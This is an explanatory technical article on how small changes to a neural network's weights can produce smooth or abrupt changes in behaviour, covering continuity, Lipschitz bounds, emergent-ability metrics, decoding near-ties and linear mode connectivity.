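# Smooth and abrupt behaviour change in neural networks under small parameter changes

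## What counts as a small change and a smooth response

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Together with the network's fixed layout, the weights determine its output for any input. Language models such as ChatGPT are neural networks. Meta's Llama 3 family runs from 8 billion weights to 405 billion, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026). Developers often keep adjusting the weights after a model first works, and someone who tested the earlier version will want to know how much of the test still holds. People disagree about whether a small change to the weights usually produces a small change in behaviour, partly because they mean different things by "small".

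### From weights to behaviour

A network's weights are the coordinates of a single point in space. A network with two weights is a point on a plane, and one with 8 billion is a point in a space of 8 billion dimensions. A change to the weights (a perturbation) is a step from one point to another, with a length and a direction.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If only two tokens were possible, with logits of 1 and 1.5, their probabilities would be 38% and 62%. Software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

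Training requires a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. For a language model learning from text, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Gradient descent calculates how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where w is the list of weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of its slopes, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

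Fine-tuning continues this process from an already trained network, with a smaller dataset or a new objective. Supervised fine-tuning trains the network to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning makes outputs more probable when they earn a high reward, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) reduces the number of trained parameters by freezing each weight matrix W and training two thin matrices A and B, so that the new matrix is W + AB. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million parameters, while the smallest possible adapter, of rank 1, trains only 8,192. Because A and B are thin, the change can point in only a few directions per layer.

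### Continuity, with one exception

The standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, consists of continuous operations such as multiplication, addition and exponentials. A chain of continuous operations is continuous, so the logits for a given text cannot jump as the weights change continuously. Between its matrix multiplications, a network applies simple nonlinear functions called activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that if these are smooth, the internal vector from which a transformer predicts the next token is a real-analytic function of the weights. This property is stronger than continuity and means that the function equals a convergent power series near every point. The logits are a linear transformation of that vector, so they are real-analytic too. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric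 Robustness* (2025) applies the argument to SiLU, a smooth activation. The older ReLU activation outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it has a kink at zero. A ReLU network is still continuous in its weights, and it has a derivative everywhere except where some unit's input is exactly zero.

Sparse mixture-of-experts models, which are now widely used, are the exception. Each expert layer contains many sub-networks ("experts") and a small router that scores them, and only the few top-scoring experts process a given token. When two experts nearly tie for the last place, a tiny change to the router's weights can swap one for the other, and the output jumps. Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026), in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, describe the selection as discontinuous in the router's parameters. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic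 Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, studied changes to the input rather than to the weights, and showed that the model is smooth between ties and that exact ties take up zero volume in the space of inputs. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) similarly shows that, as the weights change, the routing can jump for a single input but varies continuously on average over inputs, provided the router keeps its experts distinct and the inputs do not cluster near ties.

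### How steep is the function?

Continuity rules out jumps, but a steep enough slope is hard to tell from a cliff. The Lipschitz constant puts a number on steepness. A function f has Lipschitz constant K over a region if, for any two points w and w + d in that region,

‖f(w + d) − f(w)‖ ≤ K‖d‖,

where the bars stand for length. The output never moves more than K times as far as the weights did. K is only a ceiling, as *Towards Robust Neural Networks with Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) points out: the actual change may be much smaller.

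For neural networks, the provable upper bounds on how much the output can change when the weights change are often too high to be useful. A theorem in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) bounds the change in output by (2CBD)^L × n times the largest change in any one weight. Here L is the number of hidden layers, D the width of the widest layer, n the number of weights, B a limit on the size of the weights and C a limit on the steepness of the activation. With ten hidden layers of a thousand units, and B and C both equal to 1, (2CBD)^L is about 10^33. Tighter bounds exist for networks whose layers amplify little. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) restates one that grows with depth as R^(L−1), where R limits how much each layer's matrix can amplify its input. This factor is 1 if R is 1, but over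 500 million if R is 2 and there are 30 layers. The true constant is not readily available because, as *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) explains, finding it would mean searching all weights and all inputs for the steepest spot.

For small steps there is a sharper tool, the first-order approximation:

f(w + d) ≈ f(w) + J·d.

The Jacobian, J, is a table with one row per output and one column per weight. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes when only that weight changes. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) uses the formula to describe fine-tuning a single layer. The formula treats the network as linear around w, so it leaves out curvature, whose contribution grows with the square of the step.

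How well the linear approximation works across a whole fine-tuning run is less settled. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports small errors, between 0.0065 and 0.018, for a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model and an 8-billion-weight Llama model on two simple tasks. But Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, note that ordinary fine-tuning sometimes moves the weights outside the region where the approximation holds. To keep them inside it, they penalise the squared distance from the original weights, and they prove a limit on the gap between the real network and its linear approximation. The limit requires a strong penalty or a short run, but if the penalty is too strong, the network learns the new task poorly.

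### A network with two weights

*On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues, 2020) discusses the network f(x) = a·b·x. With a = 100 and b = 0.01, an input of x = 1 gives an output of 1.

Adding a step of length 0.01 to a gives an output of 100.01 × 0.01 = 1.0001, an increase of a hundredth of a percent. Adding the same step to b doubles the output to 100 × 0.02 = 2. The Jacobian has the entries b·x = 0.01 for a and a·x = 100 for b, so the slope along b is 10,000 times the slope along a. If f is the logit for "yes" and the logit for "no" stays at 1.5, the step in b raises the probability of "yes" from 38% to 62%, while the step in a leaves it at 38%.

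Changing the weights in some directions barely affects the output. For example, raising a by 0.01 while lowering b by 0.000001 keeps the output within a hundred-millionth of 1. The weights a = b = 1 compute the same function, but changing either weight by 0.01 from there changes the output by 1%.

This function is smooth, so knowing that a network is continuous is little help in predicting how it responds to a small change. The response depends on how steep the network's function is in the direction of that change.

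### Measures of "small"

The simplest measure is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. It grows with the size of the network. If each of 7 billion weights moves by 0.001, the length is about 84. It also ignores what the weights do. Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the network's outputs exactly the same, but the new weights may be far from the old ones. Song and Zheng count (n!)^L such rearrangements for L hidden layers of n units each.

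Dividing the size of a step by the size of the weights gives a better measure. In the example above, the step in b was 100% of b and the step in a was 0.01% of a. Bernstein and colleagues argue for doing this layer by layer, because relative changes compound as a signal passes through the network. For the two-weight network, the relative change in the output is at most (1 + |Δa|/|a|)(1 + |Δb|/|b|) − 1. For deep networks, the product runs over all layers, and a further factor accounts for matrices that stretch some inputs more than others. Even without that factor, if every layer changes by 1%, the bound is 17% for 16 layers and 170% for 100 layers. Bernstein and colleagues also perturbed the weights of networks trained on handwritten digits along the gradient of the loss. In a 16-layer network, the loss rose almost exponentially with the relative size of the perturbation, while in a two-layer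 network it rose much less.

The measured size of a change also depends on how it is averaged. *TopoTuner* (2026) calculates the relative change in each weight and then averages these values. The result was between 13% and 26% for three models of 7 to 8 billion weights after full fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Weights close to zero inflate this average, because even a tiny shift is a large fraction of them. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, divided the length of the whole change by the length of the whole set of weights, and got 15–16% for supervised fine-tuning and under 0.2% for reinforcement learning and DPO.

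Another way to measure a change is to count the weights that moved. In the *TopoTuner* runs, 15% to 31% of the weights changed by more than a millionth. Such counts depend heavily on the number format. Shiromani trained a small Qwen model twice on identical data at a low learning rate. Practically all the weights changed when training kept a 32-bit copy of them, but 99% never changed when it used only 16-bit weights, because rounding erased every tiny update.

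KL divergence measures how much a model's outputs change, regardless of how much its weights change. If the original model gives token i the probability p_i and the changed model gives it q_i, the divergence at that position in the text is the sum of p_i log(p_i/q_i) over all tokens. It is zero when the two models agree, and researchers average it over many positions. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the divergence on a new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, the loss of old skills during fine-tuning, in a toy image classifier and 71% in language models. Neither the size nor the sparsity of the weight change tracked forgetting consistently. The link between divergence and forgetting may be looser, since *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52, which means that a straight-line fit would account for about 27% of the variation.

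Shiromani combined relative length and KL divergence in a quantity called leverage. Leverage is the divergence a weight change causes per unit of squared relative length, divided by the same ratio for random changes from the same starting point. A leverage of 1 means the change has no more effect for its size than a random one. The table gives values for openly released models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

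| Training stage | Relative length of the change | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (two long stretches) | 37–38% | 0.8–0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| DPO | 0.04–0.14% | 378–22,570 |

These are rates for very short steps, so they do not mean that DPO changes a model more in total than pretraining does. They also vary with the text. The reinforcement-learning stage of one model, Tülu 3, had a leverage of 1,476 on mathematics and 112 on Wikipedia articles. The rates do show that the length of a step alone is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes, and two other papers support this. In *Not How Many, But Which* (2026), training only randomly chosen weights barely altered behaviour, although the weights moved about as far as in runs that did alter it. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes two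 models of 120 billion weights that shifted by similar amounts, about 3 parts in 100,000, but had dissimilar gains on benchmarks.

Other people use "small change" to mean a small amount of training, measured in steps or examples. How far each step moves the parameters depends on the learning rate. In Shiromani's DPO runs on the small Qwen model, 600 steps left the parameters 0.03% away from their starting point at the lowest learning rate and 3% away at the highest.

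Finally, "small" can refer to the number of characters changed in the training code. A single minus sign turns maximising into minimising, and a coding error reversed the reward when OpenAI fine-tuned its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Such an edit affects the weights only when training runs.

A change can be small by one of these measures and large by another. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model of 7.6 billion weights by reinforcement learning on mathematics while training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1, compared with 55.2 for full fine-tuning. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of the 13 numbers over many of the model's weight matrices, so a huge number of weights changed. The model may have met similar problems in pretraining, as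 Morris and colleagues acknowledge, in which case it had less to learn from this training.

### Three different questions

Arguments about small changes also differ in what is supposed to happen after the change.

- Nearby point: alter the weights of a trained network slightly and run it. How different is its behaviour?
- Nearby start: alter the weights slightly, then train both versions further in the same way. How different are they at the end?
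- Altered objective: start from the same weights and train on a slightly different objective. How different is the result?

Continuity, Lipschitz constants and the first-order approximation, as set out above, apply directly to comparing two networks with nearby parameters. If both networks are then trained further, each step also changes the gap between them. To first order, a step of gradient descent multiplies a small gap by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. The gap shrinks in directions where the loss curves upwards, unless the learning rate is too high, and widens where it curves downwards. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of −1, the gap grows by 1% per step and is about 21,000 times as wide after a thousand steps. With a curvature of +1, it shrinks to about 1/23,000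 of its original width. A perfectly smooth training procedure can therefore move two nearly identical networks further apart, although real curvature changes during training, so these figures are not forecasts.

Some fine-tuning is still quite repeatable. Shiromani re-ran the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, twice from the published starting weights, shuffling the training examples differently each time. The runs ended 0.0859% and 0.0855% away from the start, compared with 0.0852% for the published model, and had leverages of 1,447 and 1,504, compared with 1,452. This is encouraging, but it is not quite a test of starting from slightly different weights, because only the order of the data changed. Two networks can also be equally far from the start in different directions, so matching figures do not guarantee matching answers to any particular prompt.

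A change to the training objective affects every step. Reversing the sign of the loss moves the result of the first gradient descent step from w − η∇L to w + η∇L. The two networks are only 2η‖∇L‖ apart and behave almost identically. Thousands of steps later they may have nothing in common, even though neither changed abruptly along the way. Milder changes to the objective also have an effect. Shiromani repeated part of the OLMo-2 training with a more standard DPO loss than the published one, which averages over the length of each answer and weights preferences more heavily. With the more standard loss, leverage was 5.5 to 7.3 times lower at the same distance from the start. Swapping the dataset instead lowered it by a factor of 1.8, and reshuffling the examples changed it by at most 11%.

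## How gradual changes inside a network can show as sudden changes in behaviour

The continuity argument above applies to logits and probabilities, but users see text, and researchers often look only at a score for that text. Turning logits into text and text into a score can involve discontinuous steps, so a smooth change in the logits can produce a sudden change in behaviour.

### When two logits cross

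Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, so only the order of the logits matters. For a model choosing between "yes" and "no", the margin is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". If a weight change moves the margin evenly from −4 to 4, the probability of "yes" rises smoothly from 2% to 98%, but the greedy answer switches from "no" to "yes" when the margin reaches 0. Moving the margin from −0.1 to 0.1 reverses the answer while adding only five percentage points to the probability, whereas moving it from 1 to 4 adds 25 points without changing the answer.

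Near-ties between the top two tokens are common enough that rounding errors can change which one a model picks. BF16 and FP16 both store numbers in 16 bits but round them differently. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and Zhou (2026) ran six models of 1.1 to 7 billion weights in both formats, with the same prompts and hardware. The greedy outputs differed for 49% to 100% of prompts. Whether a token flipped depended mainly on how the margin between the top two logits compared with the amount rounding shifted it. More precise arithmetic removes most of the flips. For a DeepSeek model of 7 billion weights on mathematics problems, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that over 90% of greedy outputs varied between computing set-ups in BF16, against 2.2% with 32-bit numbers.

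One changed token can alter all the text after it, because the model computes each later token from the text so far. Liu, Xie and colleagues measured this effect in OLMo-2-1B in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026). They made tiny changes to the weights, or to the optimiser's record of past gradients, and then trained the original and the altered copy for 200 more steps on identical data. The two models' losses differed by only 0.0006 on average, and their top-ranked tokens differed at 2.3% of positions, but a third of the texts they generated with greedy decoding were different.

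The same treatment had a much larger effect on a model of 77 million weights at a sensitive point in its training. A weight change of 0.00001 led to different top tokens at 36% of positions, and under 1% of the greedy texts stayed the same, although the loss again barely moved. Near-ties cannot fully explain this. The divergence between the two copies' output probabilities was over 300 times as large as in OLMo, so the extra training had changed the probabilities themselves. The result concerns training from nearby starting points, and gives little evidence of what the weight change would have done without further training.

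### Answers that need every token right

A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong character may not run. If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability p^L. The table shows this probability for a 20-token answer.

| Probability of getting each token right | Chance that all 20 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
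|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

The increase from 0.90 to 0.99 looks modest in the first column but looks like a new ability in the second. With 200 tokens, success rises by almost the same amount, from 13% to 82%, between 0.99 and 0.999. The curve is smooth, but someone who tests one model on each side of the steep part will see failure followed by success.

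In real text, mistakes on different tokens are not independent. When they tend to occur together, the curve is less steep. In the extreme case, a model gets either every token right or every token wrong, and the chance of a correct answer is p.

### Scores with a cut-off

Researchers often have one language model grade another's answers and then count the answers on one side of a cut-off. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts a coherent answer as misaligned if the judge scores its alignment below 30 out of 100. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes this kind of measure as A = P(Z > τ), the probability that a continuous quantity Z exceeds a threshold τ, and notes that A can change sharply even if the distribution of Z changes smoothly.

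The change in behaviour is sharper when Z has a smaller spread. Suppose a weight change lowers a model's average grade from 35 to 25, and the grades follow a bell curve. If their standard deviation is 2, the share of answers below a cut-off of 30 rises from 0.6% to 99.4%. If it is 20, the share rises only from 40% to 60%.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Much of the research on threshold effects comes from a debate about model size rather than small weight changes. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and larger ones suddenly showed. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps probably came from the choice of metric. They noted that loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. If that loss is ℓ, the probability of the correct token is e^(−ℓ),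 and the probability of a correct answer of L tokens is roughly e^(−ℓL). Accuracy on a test that requires an exact match will then rise sharply, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they instead scored the same outputs by how many token insertions, deletions or replacements were needed to correct them, the improvement was gradual. Some of the smaller models' apparent failure came from short tests, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions. With more questions, all four models scored above chance.

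Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had listed there appeared under two metrics. One was exact match, and the other gave a point only if the correct option had the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps deliberately by choosing a different metric. The error of some small image-reconstruction networks fell smoothly with size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose sharply.

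This shows that a metric can make gradual change look like a jump, and that this probably happened in many published cases. Some jumps may still be real, and Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities. Their arithmetic test also had few points on the curve. The two largest models had 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights, and the curve could be steep somewhere in that unmeasured 26-fold gap.

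### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, on multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct option all began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This is evidence against a pure metric effect, although it doesn't show that the improvement was abrupt once it began. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation among the tasks with jumps under continuous metrics. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total range of scores by the typical step between model sizes. For example, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and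 90% get a value of 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent even though the last step is a rise of 70 percentage points.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia models of 14 to 410 million weights, with ten training runs for each size. In a task that required repeating a sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two neighbouring checkpoints. The attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, changed at the same time. Copying the later patterns into the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the improvement.

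The attention result is stronger evidence than the jump in probability. Probability is a continuous but nonlinear function of the logits, so a margin that rises steadily from −4 to 4 between two checkpoints can look like a jump. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, and the weights may change a lot in that time. The ability appeared quickly compared with the length of training, but the weight change that produced it may not have been tiny. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports sudden changes during training in several continuous measures at once, including KL divergence and word length.

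In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices, such as its starting weights) and tested them on additions longer than any in the training data. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters: those that had learned to handle longer sums and those that had not. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured a continuous loss instead of accuracy. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could easily see a jump in performance.

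They found the same split in a pretrained Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights. They made 80 versions of the model, each with different random weights in the last attention layer and output layer, and trained each version on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and others did not. The experiment shows that similar training can lead to distinct outcomes. Because whole layers differed between the starting points, it does not show how close two starting points can be and still lead to different outcomes.

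*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers do not yet know which of the remaining jumps reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a more practical objection to calling these jumps a mirage, arguing that what a metric shows about mastery of the task matters as well as its mathematical form. Someone who needs a working program gains little from a model that gets 90% of the tokens right. If a small weight change makes a model comply with a dangerous request it used to refuse, the harm is the same whether or not the logits moved smoothly. But the cause of a jump does matter for prediction. If a threshold produced it, the margin was probably shrinking beforehand, and tracking that margin could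 have given a warning.

### Averages can hide jumps

Continuous metrics also have a weakness, because they are usually averages and can hide sudden changes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens in more than a hundred training runs, with models of up to 6 billion weights. The loss on a typical token stayed nearly flat, dropped within a short stretch of training and then levelled off. Different tokens dropped at different times, so the average followed a smooth curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, likewise found that the overall loss hid sudden improvements on groups of related examples.

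Averages of pass-or-fail scores can hide changes too. When Liu and colleagues perturbed the small model at its sensitive point, 28 of its 200 answers on a test of physical common sense changed, but the gains and losses cancelled out and accuracy stayed at 56%. The same perturbation later in training changed none of the answers.

### Random weight changes, scored in two ways

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to all the weights of trained chat models, without further training, and increased it step by step. On a benchmark based on likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to given text, the performance of Qwen2.5-7B changed smoothly. When the model had to generate answers and each answer was scored 0 or 1, its score stayed nearly flat and then fell steeply. On programming problems, the score was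 0.88 without noise, 0.86 at a noise level of 0.002 (the standard deviation of the change to each weight) and 0.74 at 0.004, then fell to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006.

Thresholds could produce both parts of this curve. If a correct token's margin falls from 4 to 0.1, the token remains the greedy choice, although in a two-way choice its probability falls from 98% to 52%. The score changes little while the important margins stay positive, but drops quickly once some of them turn negative, because one wrong token can break a program.

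Chen and colleagues report that the noise often changed the model's sentences while its final answers stayed right, even under greedy decoding. They call this semantic stability and argue that thresholds do not fully explain it, because noise too weak to flip any tokens would have left the text unchanged. They suggest that a flat region contains many networks that express the same answer in different words.

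The detailed evidence for this is thin, consisting of one request for help with hacking a government database, put to the original Qwen2.5-7B and nine noisy copies. All ten refused in varied wording, but the six replies that Chen and colleagues print all start with the same apology and statement that the model cannot assist. The tokens that committed the model to refusing may have had wide margins, while near-ties flipped later in the reply. If so, a threshold at the start would still explain why all ten refused. The stated noise level of 0.01 is also puzzling. The programming score had already reached zero at a lower level, so it is hard to place this example on the programming curve. A stronger test would use many mathematics problems and check whether answers stay right when the reasoning changes from an early token onwards.

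### A test for real abruptness

To test whether behaviour really changes abruptly between two sets of weights, w and w + d, one can measure it at w + αd for closely spaced values of α from 0 to 1. The test also needs a continuous measure and several random seeds.

The logit margin between two answers and the log-probability of a fixed answer are both suitable measures of gradual change. Fixing the text prevents a change in an early token from altering the context for every later one. For answers that need every token right, Zhao and colleagues use the highest loss on any single token of the correct answer. This measure changes continuously and reflects the worst-predicted token, whose effect an average would dilute. Keeping results for individual questions also helps, because changes on different questions can cancel out when combined.

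Refining the grid of points along the path shows whether a rise is a jump or a slope. If the function is smooth and the grid is fine enough, halving the spacing roughly halves the largest change between neighbouring points. At a true discontinuity, such as a switch between experts in a mixture-of-experts model, that change does not shrink towards zero however fine the grid. Standard dense models have no such jumps in their logits, so for them it is useful to measure how much of the path the steep part takes up. If a margin rises evenly from −4 to 4, the probability takes 55% of the path to go from 10% to 90%, and only the greedy answer changes at a single point. If most of the margin's rise happened within 1% of the path, the change would be abrupt even without a threshold.

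Researchers can check whether a steep stretch is typical by repeating the measurement with many directions of random noise, or by fine-tuning several times with different seeds. Plotting each run separately is best, because the average of runs that jump at different places can look smooth. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends varying the prompts, separating easy questions from hard ones and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

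This test is easiest to apply to tasks with a known right answer. It is harder to apply to alignment because, as Rao and colleagues point out, alignment has no continuous and calibrated measure. Researchers can report a judge's raw grades as well as the share of grades beyond a cut-off. They can also track the log-probabilities of fixed harmful and harmless replies, but a model may still misbehave in words those replies don't include.

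## Blending two trained networks along a straight line

Researchers have measured networks along straight lines in weight space since 2014. The line usually runs between two networks with the same layout, and the measurement is usually the loss. If A and B are the two sets of weights, each point on the line is a blend,

w(λ) = (1 − λ)A + λB,

where λ runs from 0 to 1. This is linear interpolation. A weight that equals 2 in A and 6 in B equals 3 at λ = 0.25 and 4 at λ = 0.5. The blends get no training of their own.

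### The loss barrier

The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two ends:

barrier = max over λ of L(w(λ)) − ½[L(A) + L(B)].

Suppose A has a loss of 0.30, B has 0.34, and the loss on the line peaks at 1.52. The losses at the two ends average 0.32, so the barrier is 1.20. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected (a "mode" is a trained network with low loss). Some papers use the error rate instead of the loss. Others subtract (1 − λ)L(A) + λL(B) instead of the plain average, which makes little difference when the ends have similar losses.

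A and B can behave identically even when there is a barrier between them. For example, the two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x gives the same outputs with a = 100 and b = 0.01 as with a = b = 1. If the correct output for x = 1 is 1, both versions have zero loss. Halfway between them, a is 50.5 and b is 0.505, so the output is 25.5 and the squared error is about 600. A curved path that keeps b equal to 1/a has zero loss all the way.

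### Lines from untrained to trained weights

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) introduced the method in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* to find out why training works as well as it does. Their A was a network's random starting weights, and their B was the same network after training. In most of their seven models, the loss fell smoothly from A to B. They tested 200 points within the last hundredth of one line and found no finer structure. When they joined two networks trained from different random seeds, they found a barrier of higher loss between them.

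*Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (Frankle, 2020) found the smooth slope again on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, but not on harder images. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, the loss stayed near its starting value for most of the line. For ResNet-50, trained on the much larger ImageNet, the loss did not improve at any of the 100 points on the line until the trained network itself.

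The ResNet-50 result is abrupt by the standard suggested earlier, because the steep part takes up a small share of the path. But the path runs all the way from random to trained weights, so a hundredth of it may not be a small step. Batch normalisation may also contribute to the abruptness. This type of layer rescales signals using averages recorded during training, and those averages may not fit the blended weights.

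Frankle also started the line from later points in training. For the CIFAR-10 networks, a barrier appeared between the current weights and the final ones after about 16 of 62,560 steps. It disappeared after 2,000 steps for one network and 8,000 for the other. So if a network early in training moved in a straight line to its final weights, it could get worse before it got better.

### Copying a network partway through training

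Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked when the random order of the training data stops affecting which solution a network reaches. Their method, instability analysis, has five steps:

1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two exact copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, giving each the images in a different random order and with different random alterations, such as flips.
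4. Blend the two finished networks at 30 values of λ and find the largest rise in error above the average of the ends.
5. Repeat with other values of k.

They counted a network as stable if the rise was below two percentage points, and averaged over nine runs for each setting.

When the copies separated at the very start (k = 0), only the smallest network, LeNet on MNIST, was stable. Blends of the others did no better than random guessing, although the two finished networks worked well. The barrier shrank as k grew and always vanished well before the end of training.

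| Network | Images | Point after which the barrier vanishes | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28th pass through the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18th pass through the data | 20% |

Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced this pattern by itself. Frankle and colleagues ruled this out for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 when they gave every pair a full-length training run after separation, regardless of k, and found the same barriers.

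Stable copies were far apart. Two copies of ResNet-20 that separated at step 2,000 ended up more than half as far apart as the distance the network travels during its entire training, yet every blend between them lost no test accuracy. A large step in weight space can therefore leave the error unchanged if it goes in the right direction, while a step of the same length towards an unrelated network can ruin performance.

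### A single small change during training

The two copies in that experiment receive different data until training ends, so many small differences in training separate them. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) tested a single change instead. They copied a network, changed the copy's weights once, and then trained both versions on the same data in the same order, with fully repeatable arithmetic. Without the change, the two ended up exactly the same. The experiment directly tests the "nearby start" question set out earlier.

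The experiments used two kinds of change to the weights. One followed the gradient of the loss on a random batch of examples, like an extra training step, and the other was random noise spread over all directions. The size of each change was measured relative to the size of the network's weights at the start of training.

For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, the results depended heavily on timing:

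- At the start, a change of 0.01% led to a large barrier between the finished networks. Changing a single weight, roughly one in a million, was enough to create a barrier. That change was smaller than the rounding noise that ordinary hardware introduces.
- At 0.5% of the way through training, or step 125, the same changes led to much smaller barriers.
- Halfway through, only changes of about 10% left any barrier at all.

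At the start of training, the direction of the change hardly mattered, and both random noise and changes along the gradient caused high barriers. Later in training, changes along the gradient did more harm than random noise of the same size.

The changes affected which solution the network reached but had little effect on how good that solution was. Across all settings, the altered networks had an average test accuracy of 88% to 90%. Lengthening the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually, lowered the barriers, as did making the network wider and shallower. Doing both did not remove the barriers caused by changes at the start of training.

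In the linear model of training described earlier, the gap between two networks grows exponentially wherever the loss curves downwards. Altıntaş and colleagues looked for exponential growth but found it in neither the distance between the networks nor the barrier. The linear model therefore does not predict well how far two real training runs will separate.

Fine-tuning, which starts from a trained network, was much more stable in the image experiments. Altıntaş and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Changes of between 0.001% and 1% near the start of fine-tuning gave barriers of 0.00. The two networks' weights still ended 39.4 units apart after a 0.001% change and 40.4 units apart after a 1% change, so the size of the change had almost no effect on the final distance. When the network was instead trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100,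 changes of this size gave barriers of at most 0.01.

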